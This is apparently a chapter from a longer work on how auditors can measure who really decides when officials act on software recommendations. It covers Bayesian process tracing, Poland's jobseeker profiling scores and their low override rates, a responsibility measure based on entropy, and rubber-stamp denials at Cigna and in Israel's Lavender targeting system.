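Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the four labels are unnecessary because evidence differs only in strength. They recommend asking how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true. Let *A* stand for "the adviser decided" and *O* for "the official decided", meaning that she would have closed the office anyway. For a piece of evidence *E*, Bayes' rule gives

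odds of *A* against *O* after seeing *E* = odds before × *P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | *O*)

where *P*(*E* | *A*) is the probability of *E* if *A* is true.

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The investigator then finds a draft letter, dated a week before the report arrived, telling staff that their office will stay open. If the official was planning to keep it open, there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that such a letter would exist and survive in the files. If she was going to close it anyway, the chance is perhaps 5 percent, since a junior colleague could have drafted the letter by mistake. The ratio of the two chances is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so the odds become 8 to 1 and the probability that the adviser decided rises from 50 to 89 percent. A sceptic who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the official would end at 2 to 1 in favour of the adviser, a probability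 of 67 percent.

A ratio of 8 is useful but not overwhelming evidence. Fairfield and Charman express the strength of evidence in decibels, taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The draft letter comes to about 9 decibels, and they suggest roughly 30, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. They also criticise a published example of a smoking gun in which the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of 4, or only 6 decibels.

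The figures for the letter are guesses, and Fairfield and Charman admit that numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. Such numbers help mainly to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks junior staff often draft letters on wrong assumptions can replace 5 percent with 20 percent, which cuts the ratio to 2.

### Asking the people involved

Interviews can be misleading because both sides have reasons to misrepresent who influenced a policy. Lobbyists want their members or clients to believe that the money was well spent. Decision-makers want to look independent, and Dür quotes a survey of the field that describes their "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Advisers may also play down their success so that opponents do not organise against them.

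Fairfield and Charman therefore treat the evidence as "this person said X" and not as X itself. In the example, the consultant says that he persuaded the official. Because he would like the credit, he would say this with a probability of perhaps 0.9 if he had persuaded her and 0.6 if he had not, a ratio of 1.5. The official says that she made up her own mind. She would say this with a probability of 0.8 if he had persuaded her and 0.95 if he had not, a ratio of 0.84. Together, the two interviews move the odds that he persuaded her from 8 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If she had instead admitted that the report changed her mind, with a probability of 0.2 if it had and 0.02 if it had not, her interview alone would have multiplied the odds by ten.

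Multiplying the ratios like this works only if each probability takes account of the evidence already counted. If the consultant had seen the draft letter before his interview, for example, he might have made his story match it.

Honest people also misremember. Lord Cockfield, the commissioner who wrote the Commission's programme, recalled that he and Delors came up with the 1992 deadline in conversation. Harryvan notes that Delors's memoirs instead credit the Dutch diplomat Max Kohnstamm, and one of Delors's former aides supports that version.

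In surveys of attributed influence, researchers put such questions to many people at once. They ask advisers to rate their own influence or one another's, or ask observers to rate all the advisers. Christensen cites a survey of more than 2,000 Australian public servants about the sources they use, and another of over 350 heads of unit in ministries across more than 100 countries about advice from international organisations. Surveys are cheap and allow comparisons between countries, and a respondent's overall impression can cover lobbying, public campaigns and private contacts together.

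These surveys, however, measure reputation. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups' power. Dür adds that outside experts may repeat received wisdom or generalise from one famous case. A survey also reveals little about a particular decision, because few people saw who influenced it.

Christensen expects officials to exaggerate the influence of experts, since basing policy on knowledge is respectable. With software, the bias could go either way. An official whose job is to decide for herself has a reason to understate how much she relied on a recommendation, but she might overstate it if she wants to shift some of the blame for a harsh decision.

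### Comparing the outcome with what each side wanted

Studies of preference attainment skip the testimony about who persuaded whom. The researcher places each party's initial position and the final decision on a scale and measures the distances. Dür describes a study of fifteen proposals for European laws by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who compared what interest groups wanted with how national positions changed. Their measure of a group's influence was

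| *group* − *ministry at the start* | − | *group* − *final position* |

Suppose a group wants a policy at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the ministry's position starts at 3 and ends at 5. The distance between them shrinks from 5 to 3, so the group scores 2. Researchers can repeat this across many decisions, and they can detect secret influence because it should still show in the outcome.

The score does not prove that the group caused the movement. An actor can get its way because the decision-maker already agreed with it, because public opinion pushed in the same direction, or because a stronger ally caused the movement. The benefits software scored 95 percent by this method on Monday, but the official might have made all nineteen matching decisions without it.

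The opposite error occurs when a group prevents a worse outcome. Suppose the same group wants 8, and the ministry moves from 5 to 4 but would have moved to 2 if the group had stayed silent. The group scores −1 even though it moved the outcome two points closer to its own position.

The positions are also hard to establish. A lobbyist may open with an extreme demand as a bargaining tactic, and a ministry may already have adjusted its first proposal to allow for objections it expects. Because issues differ in importance, a group's success rate can understate its influence. Dür points out that a group that wins on 20 percent of issues may care only about those.

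A variant called paired comparison compares every pair of actors, which means 45 pairs for ten actors. The actor whose position was closer to the outcome gets a point, and each gets half a point for a tie. Researchers then have to judge whether each success was due to influence or to something else, such as a powerful ally. In an application to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored well below the EU and Japan and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects that this happened because the method penalises extreme positions. An actor with an extreme position can move a decision a long way and still end up further from it than a moderate who did nothing.

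Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he recommends combining them. Using both can show which decisions deserve a closer look, but it does not determine which result to believe when they conflict.

### Following words and citations

Text reuse analysis searches final decisions for sequences of words from earlier advice, using programs like those that detect plagiarism. It automates the kind of comparison anyone could make between Philadelphia's two versions of its section on participation. Researchers have used it to study how much US Supreme Court opinions borrow from the briefs that outside groups submit. Unlike preference attainment, it does not require anyone to match advice to decisions beforehand.

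Copied words may be trivial, though. Christensen notes that officials also copy procedural details and background, or repeat a proposal to reject it. Text matching also misses advice that is given over the telephone or that the official puts into her own words. Even a complete match does not show whether the official checked the text before signing it.

Citation analysis counts how often decisions refer to an adviser's publications, or maps the references as a network to find the most central ones. Christensen and a colleague used it to compare the influence of more than 600 expert commissions on government white papers. But governments sometimes cite research to make a policy look evidence-based, and sometimes to disagree with the research. Some of these differences even out across many citations, but a single citation proves little. Similarly, if a letter refusing benefits mentions the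 software's score, the score could be the reason for the refusal, or the mention could be standard text that appears in every letter.

### When the adviser is software

All of this assumes that the adviser has preferences. Christensen requires experts to have at least some that do not mirror other people's, and he considers his concept ill suited to consultancies for hire and advocacy think tanks, whose independence is doubtful. Software that marks claims "refuse" is a more extreme case. The ministry may have asked for a strict cut-off because it wanted to pay fewer claims. The cut-off may be the vendor's default, which nobody at the ministry checked. Or the system may count a two-week job as permanent work because clerks once entered both under the same code, in which case the recommendation reflects nobody's preference.

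Preference attainment cannot distinguish these cases. A researcher can calculate how often decisions match the software's output, but the software has no prior preferences to compare them with. She has to use documents written before the system was in use to find out what the ministry and the vendor wanted, then compare the decisions with that.

Jacobs observes that people who can choose their agents tend to choose ones who share their goals, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent acted on his own beliefs or to please the person who chose him. Likewise, a ministry tends to buy software that suits its policy. If refusals then rise and officials' decisions usually match the software's recommendations, the officials may be deferring to the software, following the ministry's policy, or both.

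An auditor can still ask whether a claim would have ended differently without the recommendation, because this causal question does not depend on preferences. Software also gives her two advantages that lobbying researchers lack.

A system can log everything it shows the official and when. If officials also have to enter a provisional decision, the log can provide the evidence for the hoop test from the closed benefits office. If an official recorded "refuse" before the recommendation appeared on her screen, the recommendation did not cause her refusal. But a log that begins with the recommendation leaves out the agenda-setting that determined which claims she saw, so the log has to start earlier.

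The other advantage is that the auditor can rerun the software. Nobody can test what would have happened in 1985 without Dekker, but the auditor can delete the two-week job from a claimant's file and see whether the software's answer changes from "refuse" to "grant". She needs the same version of the software with the same settings. Some systems, including many that generate text, can give different answers to the same input, so she may need to run each file many times and compare how often each answer appears.

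Reruns can also help divide responsibility among the people behind a system. Suppose 1,000 old claims produce 200 recommendations to refuse at the vendor's default cut-off and 260 at the stricter one that the ministry chose. The ministry's choice then accounts for 60 recommendations. If correcting the treatment of short-term jobs reduces the 260 to 245, that unintended mistake accounts for 15, some of which may be among the same 60. To learn how many of these recommendations led to refusals that would not otherwise have happened, the auditor also has to study what officials decide when they see no recommendation.

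## Polish job centres: how often officials overrode the score

Few agencies know what their officials would decide without a recommendation, but many know how often officials change one, because the software records the changes. One of the best-known counts comes from Poland, where job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Researchers often repeat that staff accepted the automatic result in 99.4 percent of cases.

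### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

The system was a simple points formula, without machine learning, that used 24 answers about each person. The software took 8 of the answers, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment, from the job centre's records. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the replies on a fixed list of options, which the ministry advised counsellors to hide from the jobseeker.

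In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reproduce some of the questions. One asked what the person was ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The options included moving house, commuting more than an hour and a half each way, working without a contract and "I'm not ready to do anything". Another asked what made it hard to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record.

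Each answer, or combination of answers, scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points separately for how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to take it up. It multiplied the totals by coefficients, compared the results with fixed cut-offs and recommended one of three profiles. The shares below come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a German internet research institute.

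| Profile | Share of jobseekers | What it opened | What it closed or demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement and, where the job centre saw good reason, other help such as a grant to start a business | Most training and subsidised work |
| II | 65% | The widest range of help, including training, counselling and subsidised jobs | People who refused to cooperate could lose all their entitlements |
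| III | 33% | Exemption from the duty to look for work, and a few optional or outsourced programmes | All the regular programmes |

Few job centres ran the optional programmes, so most people in profile III got no support. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that this helped keep them unemployed. Jobseekers had no right to appeal against their profile, and some did not know they had a profile.

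The counsellor had formal authority over the result. She could replace the recommended profile with another if she typed a justification into the system, but she did not have to write anything to accept the recommendation.

### Where the 99.4 percent comes from

*Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, repeats the figure and credits a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The figure originally came from the labour ministry, whose software recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 ministry document reporting that staff had altered 0.58 percent of profiles.

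A footnote in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) explains that the ministry's data cover only the first half-year of profiling and that corrections probably became more frequent afterwards. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives the later figure as below 4 percent.

The best-known override figure comes from the first half-year, when staff were most rushed because job centres had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. It is also an average across staff and job centres. About half of the staff who did the profiling had never changed a result, and nearly a third of job centres had recorded no changes.

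### Why staff left the profile alone

To change a profile, a counsellor had to take the time to write a justification, knowing that the ministry could check it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

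In a 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen staff member in each of 190 job centres what they did when an automatic profile seemed wrong. Of these, 18 percent said they always corrected it, 40 percent mostly did, and 9 percent did so about half the time. A further 24 percent mostly left it unchanged, and 9 percent never corrected it.

These answers fit badly with the override rate. If "mostly" means four times in five, staff corrected about 59 percent of the profiles they thought wrong. They would then have thought only about 7 percent of profiles wrong at an override rate of 4 percent, and about 1 percent at a rate of 0.6 percent. That is very little disagreement with a tool that 44 percent of job-centre staff called useless for their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights*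 (2019).

Staff may have exaggerated how often they made corrections. But they could also disagree without being counted, because they chose which answers to tick. The list had no suitable option for homeless people, so one counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were turning someone away for lack of an address. Some counsellors skipped questions when they believed they knew the answer. According to HIIG, others adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker expected.

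When a counsellor picks answers to produce the profile she has in mind, the software records that she accepted its recommendation. Some of the 99.4 percent of cases recorded as accepted were therefore human decisions, and nobody knows how many. The override rate doesn't count them because it covers only the approval stage of the pipeline, and these counsellors influenced the result at the information stage.

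### What a low override rate can mean

Like the missing vetoes in New Haven, Poland's few overrides have several possible explanations: deference, an accurate tool or an anticipated veto.

The score's accuracy is the least convincing explanation for why officials rarely overrode it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues obtained the formula and the ministry's statistical reports and found unreliable data about jobseekers and a misapplied psychometric model. The ministry had also fitted the formula to its prior assumptions instead of to the results of its analyses. It is also unclear what an accurate profile would have been, since the law said only that help should be appropriate to a person's needs.

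An anticipated veto is more plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Staff from eight job centres helped to write the questionnaire, and 24 job centres tested it and commented on the wording. They could have removed questions or scores that their colleagues would have rejected. But when the ministry substantially changed the formula in 2015, it did so to alter the proportions of people in the three profiles, not in response to counsellors' corrections.

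Deference is the best supported of the three explanations. The workload and the warning on the screen both point to it, and a third of surveyed staff seldom or never corrected a profile they thought was wrong. To measure deference, the ministry would have had to hide the recommended profile in randomly chosen cases and compare officials' decisions with and without it, as researchers later did with a risk score for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin.

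Two Spanish tools have similar override rates but work under different conditions. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to rate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with its rating 3.2 percent of the time. Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger that a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95 percent of cases, but they were allowed to raise it but not lower it. The other 5 percent therefore leave out cases in which an officer thought the software had overstated the danger, however common those cases were. The audit covered an older version of the tool, which Spain's interior ministry replaced with VioGén 2 in January 2025.

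### The human share of a decision

An override rate counts every departure from the recommendation equally and ignores how varied the decisions are. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure called comparative causal responsibility that accounts for this variety. It estimates how much the human contributes to the outcomes on average.

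The measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. Roughly, entropy is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that someone would need to ask to find out what happened. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, because one question settles it. An outcome that everyone knows in advance has an entropy of zero. For an outcome *X* whose possible values *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is

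*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Let *X* be the official's final decision and *Y* the system's output. The human share is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The denominator is how uncertain someone is about the official's decision before seeing the system's output, and the numerator is how uncertain they remain after seeing it. The share is 0 if the official always follows the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are statistically independent of the recommendations.

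For the Polish system, suppose that the software recommended the three profiles in 2, 65 and 33 percent of cases. Suppose also that staff changed 0.6 percent of the recommendations for each profile, moving half of those people to each of the other two. The uncertainty about a person's final profile is then *H*(*X*) = 1.06 bits. For someone who has seen the recommendation, there is a 99.4 percent chance that it stood and a 0.3 percent chance of each alternative, so

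*H*(*X* | *Y*) = 0.994 × log₂(1/0.994) + 2 × 0.003 × log₂(1/0.003) = 0.059 bits

The human share is 0.059 / 1.06, or about 0.056. If staff always moved people from a given profile to the same alternative, the share would be about 0.05.

The share is easy to misread as a percentage of decisions. If staff override 4 percent of recommendations, with the overrides again spread evenly, the share rises to 0.25 because entropy gives rare events a lot of weight.

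Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, apply the same ratio to records of repeated past decisions but warn that it requires stable conditions. An auditor should therefore not pool all five years of Polish data, because the ministry changed the formula in 2015 and staff probably began making more corrections.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) has an error in its expanded formula for the share. The numerator is *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*X*), where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision and the output together. This gives the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the decision, but the share needs the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows the output. The numerator should therefore be *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*), as in Douer and Meyer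 (2018). In the Polish example, the error would reduce the share from 0.056 to about 0.04.

### Two laboratory experiments

The 2019 paper tests whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played a quality inspector in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and the students accepted it as intact or rejected it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's judgement. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

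Douer and Meyer controlled how accurate the students and the classifiers were. For half the students, the two groups of rectangles overlapped a lot, which made the task hard. For the other half, they overlapped less. Every student did 100 trials with a weak classifier, which was right 69 percent of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right 87 percent of the time. The first 50 trials with each were mainly for practice. The predicted share in the table is that of an ideal user who combines her own judgment with the classifier's output in the best possible way.

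| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

As predicted, the human share of the decisions fell when the classifier was more accurate and rose when the student was more accurate. But students with the hard task relied far too little on the strong classifier, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Their higher share of the decisions came with more mistakes, which is another reason to measure influence and decision quality separately.

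In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two strong classifiers. One was set to miss almost no defects, so it also flagged 65 percent of the intact items. The model predicts that a sensible person will rely less on this classifier, even though it is just as good as the other at telling defective items from intact ones. The students did rely less on it. Their measured share of the decision was 85 percent, against a predicted 73 percent. With the other classifier, they again kept too much of the decision, 43 percent against a predicted 12 percent.

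Across the six conditions, the average predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. A correlation can be high even when predictions are too low, and two of the predictions here were more than 30 points too low.

The students also rated their own contribution. Their ratings closely followed the measured shares, but depended most on how good they thought the classifier was. An auditor who asks officials how much they contribute to decisions may therefore be partly measuring their opinions of the software.

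The results from these students don't show that job-centre staff will trust software too little. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and rejecting the classifier's advice took no extra work. Polish counsellors had to justify their disagreement in writing and might never find out whether they had been right.

### Two defects of the measure

Random overrides raise the human share. A counsellor who changed 4 percent of profiles by rolling dice, without reading the files, would have a share of 0.25, the same as a colleague who changed 4 percent after careful study. If she ignored the software and assigned every profile by dice, her share would be 1. This makes the measure a poor test of substantive approval, although a share of 1 is correct in the narrow sense that the software would not determine the profiles.

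The measure's other defect is that it lowers an official's share when she independently reaches the same answer as the software. An official might decide between "grant" and "refuse" without ever looking at the software's recommendation. If half of the claims should be granted, she and the software are each right on 95 percent of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 90 percent of claims simply because both are usually right. The measure would put her share at 0.45, although she made every decision herself. If both were right on 99 percent of claims, her share would be only 0.14.

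The formula gives the same result whether officials agree with the software because of its recommendation or because of the facts of the case. An override rate has the same weakness, so replacing it with the human share helps an auditor little unless she also knows what officials would have decided alone. The Polish share of 0.05 could mean that staff copied the software, or that they studied every file and nearly always reached the same result. Only the interview times and the survey make the second explanation hard to believe.

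### Decisions made in the formula

Both measures also leave out the earlier decision about how the software will score people. In Poland, most of the discretion had moved to that decision, which the labour ministry made.

The ministry began work on profiling in June 2012 and had a first version of the questions and scores by the end of January 2013. Parliament did not pass the law on profiling until March 2014, and the minister's regulation followed in May. The regulation listed fifteen factors for job centres to consider but did not say how much each should count. By then the ministry's team had already settled the questions and points, largely through discussion between its own officials and invited job-centre staff. One team member recalled that "we did some things a bit in the dark" because the draft law was secret.

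A statistician joined later, mainly to adjust the formula so that it would produce the proportions the ministry wanted, which were set in advance at 20 percent of jobseekers in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. Before the reform, about 90 percent of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13 percent received a place on a programme. The formula reduced the number of people with a claim to the regular programmes, so the ministry did not have to find more money or ask parliament to cut anyone's rights openly.

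In 2015 the ministry changed the target shares for the three profiles to 15, 70 and 15 percent and adjusted the formula again. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10 percent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Counsellors' recorded corrections never reached 4 percent. This one adjustment therefore probably changed more profiles than all the counsellors' overrides, and neither parliament nor the public knew about it. The ministry's control was still imperfect, since the published shares of 2, 65 and 33 percent match neither target.

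The scoring also contained judgements about how jobseekers should behave. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written contract. So did willingness to commute for longer than the law could require. A counsellor who accepted the result applied these standards whether or not she agreed with them.

Polish job centres had belonged to local government since 2000, and the ministry had no power to tell them whom to help. The software in effect gave much of that power back to the ministry in Warsaw, although counsellors kept formal authority. In 2015 the ministry noted with approval that the tool had significantly reduced differences between individual employees' decisions. Employees from eight job centres helped to choose the questions and points, and they probably influenced more profiles that way than they ever could in their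 everyday work.

An auditor with access to the stored questionnaires could measure this kind of influence by rerunning them through the 2014 and 2015 formulas. But the ministry withheld the formula from outsiders for years, saying that jobseekers would manipulate their answers if they knew the scores. It released the formula only after Panoptykon won a court case in April 2016.

Panoptykon also persuaded Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights to challenge profiling before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018. The government stopped using the system the following year. The Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, specified which personal data the job centres could use. It also noted that the questionnaire went beyond the regulation's list of factors and "therefore modifies them". The ruling did not depend on how rarely counsellors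 had disagreed with the software. Parliament could have met the main objection by copying the list of data into the statute, and the ministry could then have kept setting the points and cut-offs.

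## Cigna claims and Israeli target lists: seconds per approval

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal company records and interviews with former employees. It reported that doctors at the American health insurer had denied more than 300,000 claims in bulk over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. By comparison, Polish counsellors spent about five minutes interviewing each jobseeker.

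The time spent on each approval is useful evidence because an auditor can interpret it if she knows how long a real review takes. She doesn't need to know which claims the doctors should have paid or how they would have decided alone.

### Matching codes and signing in batches

Cigna called its system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". American doctors bill insurers with one code for the procedure and another for the patient's illness. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team at Cigna listed the tests and treatments that the company would accept for each illness. The software approves payment if the two codes match on the list. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, who signs the denials in batches. One doctor who used to work there told the reporters that signing fifty denials together took only ten seconds.

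A system like this needs no AI, since it only looks up pairs of codes. A Cigna spokesperson called PxDx a "simple tool to accelerate physician payments" that the press had "grossly mischaracterized", according to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label makes little difference to who holds the decision, because a list can settle a claim as completely as a neural network can.

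One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna wrote that the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Before PxDx, Cigna refused a claim on medical grounds only after a nurse and then a doctor had looked at it. This review could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 its managers considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Cigna had been paying for every such test without review. The managers estimated that the change would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test.

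If the managers had left the nerve test off the list, Cigna would presumably have kept paying for it. Patients would have received the same refusals if a different doctor had signed the same batches without reading them. So the managers had most of the influence over these claims, unless the doctors sometimes took a claim out of a batch and approved it. The published figures cover only denials, so we can't tell from them how often that happened.

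### The workload arithmetic

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. One person could do that in two and a half working weeks.

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the company called the figure inaccurate but offered no other. An auditor can get around this disagreement by using the number of claims. If a reviewer works *H* hours and signs *n* cases, the average time per case cannot exceed

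*t* = 3600*H* / *n* seconds

A doctor who spent all 160 working hours in a month on PxDx denials would have had 9.6 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. If she had worked every second of a 30-day month, she would have had 43 seconds per claim.

A low average review time can include a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones. If a proper review takes *m* seconds, the share of cases that could have received one is at most 3600*H* / (*mn*). If a doctor needs five minutes to open a patient's file, read it and compare it with Cigna's policy, she can review 1,920 files in 160 hours, or 3.2 percent of 60,000. That share is an upper limit on *E* in Aghion and Tirole's formula, the probability that the person with formal authority learns what a proposal is worth. If one minute is enough, the limit rises to 16 percent.

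Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica gives two-month totals from early 2022 for three of these doctors. The table is based on the assumption that each doctor spent 320 hours on these claims alone.

| Denials in two months | Longest possible average | Largest share that could have had five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | 3.2% |
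| 80,000 | 14.4 seconds | 4.8% |
| 63,000 | 18.3 seconds | 6.1% |

These limits hold only if the doctors personally handled the denials recorded under their names. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecards counted total denials, and the company did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

### Reviewing a claim or reviewing a rule

According to Cigna's part of the scheduling report, a medical director could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The patient's medical records are not on that list, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw them.

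A doctor who knows the policy by heart can compare two codes in a few seconds, so the limit of 9.6 seconds does not rule out the check that Cigna describes. An average of 1.2 seconds would barely allow her to read the codes, but she might not have to read each pair separately. At that average, she would have a minute for a batch of fifty claims. If all fifty patients had the same test for the same diagnosis, she could spend that minute considering whether the policy is right to exclude that combination before signing.

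She would then have reviewed the rule but none of the patients. That is enough only if nothing in a patient's file could change the answer. Van Terheyden's did, once an independent doctor read it. Two former Cigna doctors also said the claims sent for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. To judge a batch approval, an auditor must therefore know whether its cases were alike and whether the reviewer could remove one without rejecting the rest.

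Muney defended the system on grounds of cost, saying that individual reviews would require hiring many more medical directors. He also said PxDx only helped Cigna find claims it already had a right to refuse. He may be right about most of those claims, and a list written by competent doctors could well produce better decisions than tired doctors reviewing files one at a time. But that is an argument for replacing doctors' decisions with the list, and Cigna had promised its customers that a doctor would decide.

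### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their employers' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. California law also allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna replied that it had met both requirements because its doctors used PxDx and approved the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading of the plans, which would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with their plain language. On the state law, he reasoned that at an average of 1.2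 seconds per claim, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

Drozd's March 2025 ruling shows that he thought a signature alone would not satisfy either the plans or the statute. It doesn't establish how long the doctors spent on the claims, because Cigna had asked him to dismiss the case before trial, and he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

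The judge also dismissed much of the lawsuit. He dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves because the patients had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had never been used on their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial comes with a particular kind of letter and that the company had sent none to these three. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this lack of evidence as a common difficulty for patients who sue insurers, since they see the refusal but not the company's records of how it was made.

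The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to administer the plans as written and that it violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked that the patients have until October to request to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in this way, and that written arguments run until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

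California made its law more specific with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. The bill bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires the professional who decides to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An auditor can therefore measure how long it takes to read a clinical history and check whether the professional opened it.

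### How many patients appealed

An appeal could correct a hasty denial, but the published appeal rates are easy to misuse. Axios's *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80 percent of the denials that Cigna customers appealed were overturned. An earlier ProPublica article gives what appears to be the same figure, but only for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans within the federal health programme for older people. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, cited figures showing that members of these plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation (permission before treatment) and won about 80 percent of the time. PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so these rates don't cover them. McMorris Rodgers only raised the possibility that the rates were similar in Cigna's commercial plans.

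Ali Rogin of PBS reported that customers appealed only about 0.2 percent of the 49 million denials issued in 2021. That rate, also widely quoted, comes from federal data on many insurers. Drozd's summary of the patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) contains no appeal or reversal rate. The only such figure published for PxDx is an internal Cigna estimate that 5 percent of people would appeal.

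If that estimate was right, about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials led to an appeal and the other 285,000 stood, including any that were wrong. Even a reliable reversal rate would not give the error rate among those 285,000, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Even Van Terheyden, a physician, needed two attempts. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records did not show a previous vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. The independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

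### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and handled dozens a day.

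His workload can't confirm that he took 20 seconds per target. If he approved sixty targets in an eight-hour shift, he had up to eight minutes for each. At Cigna, the number of denials alone shows that reviewers couldn't have read most files, but here the evidence is one man's description of his own work. His account is more believable because it embarrasses him, but it also shifts some of the responsibility for the deaths from him to the machine and the commanders who approved its use.

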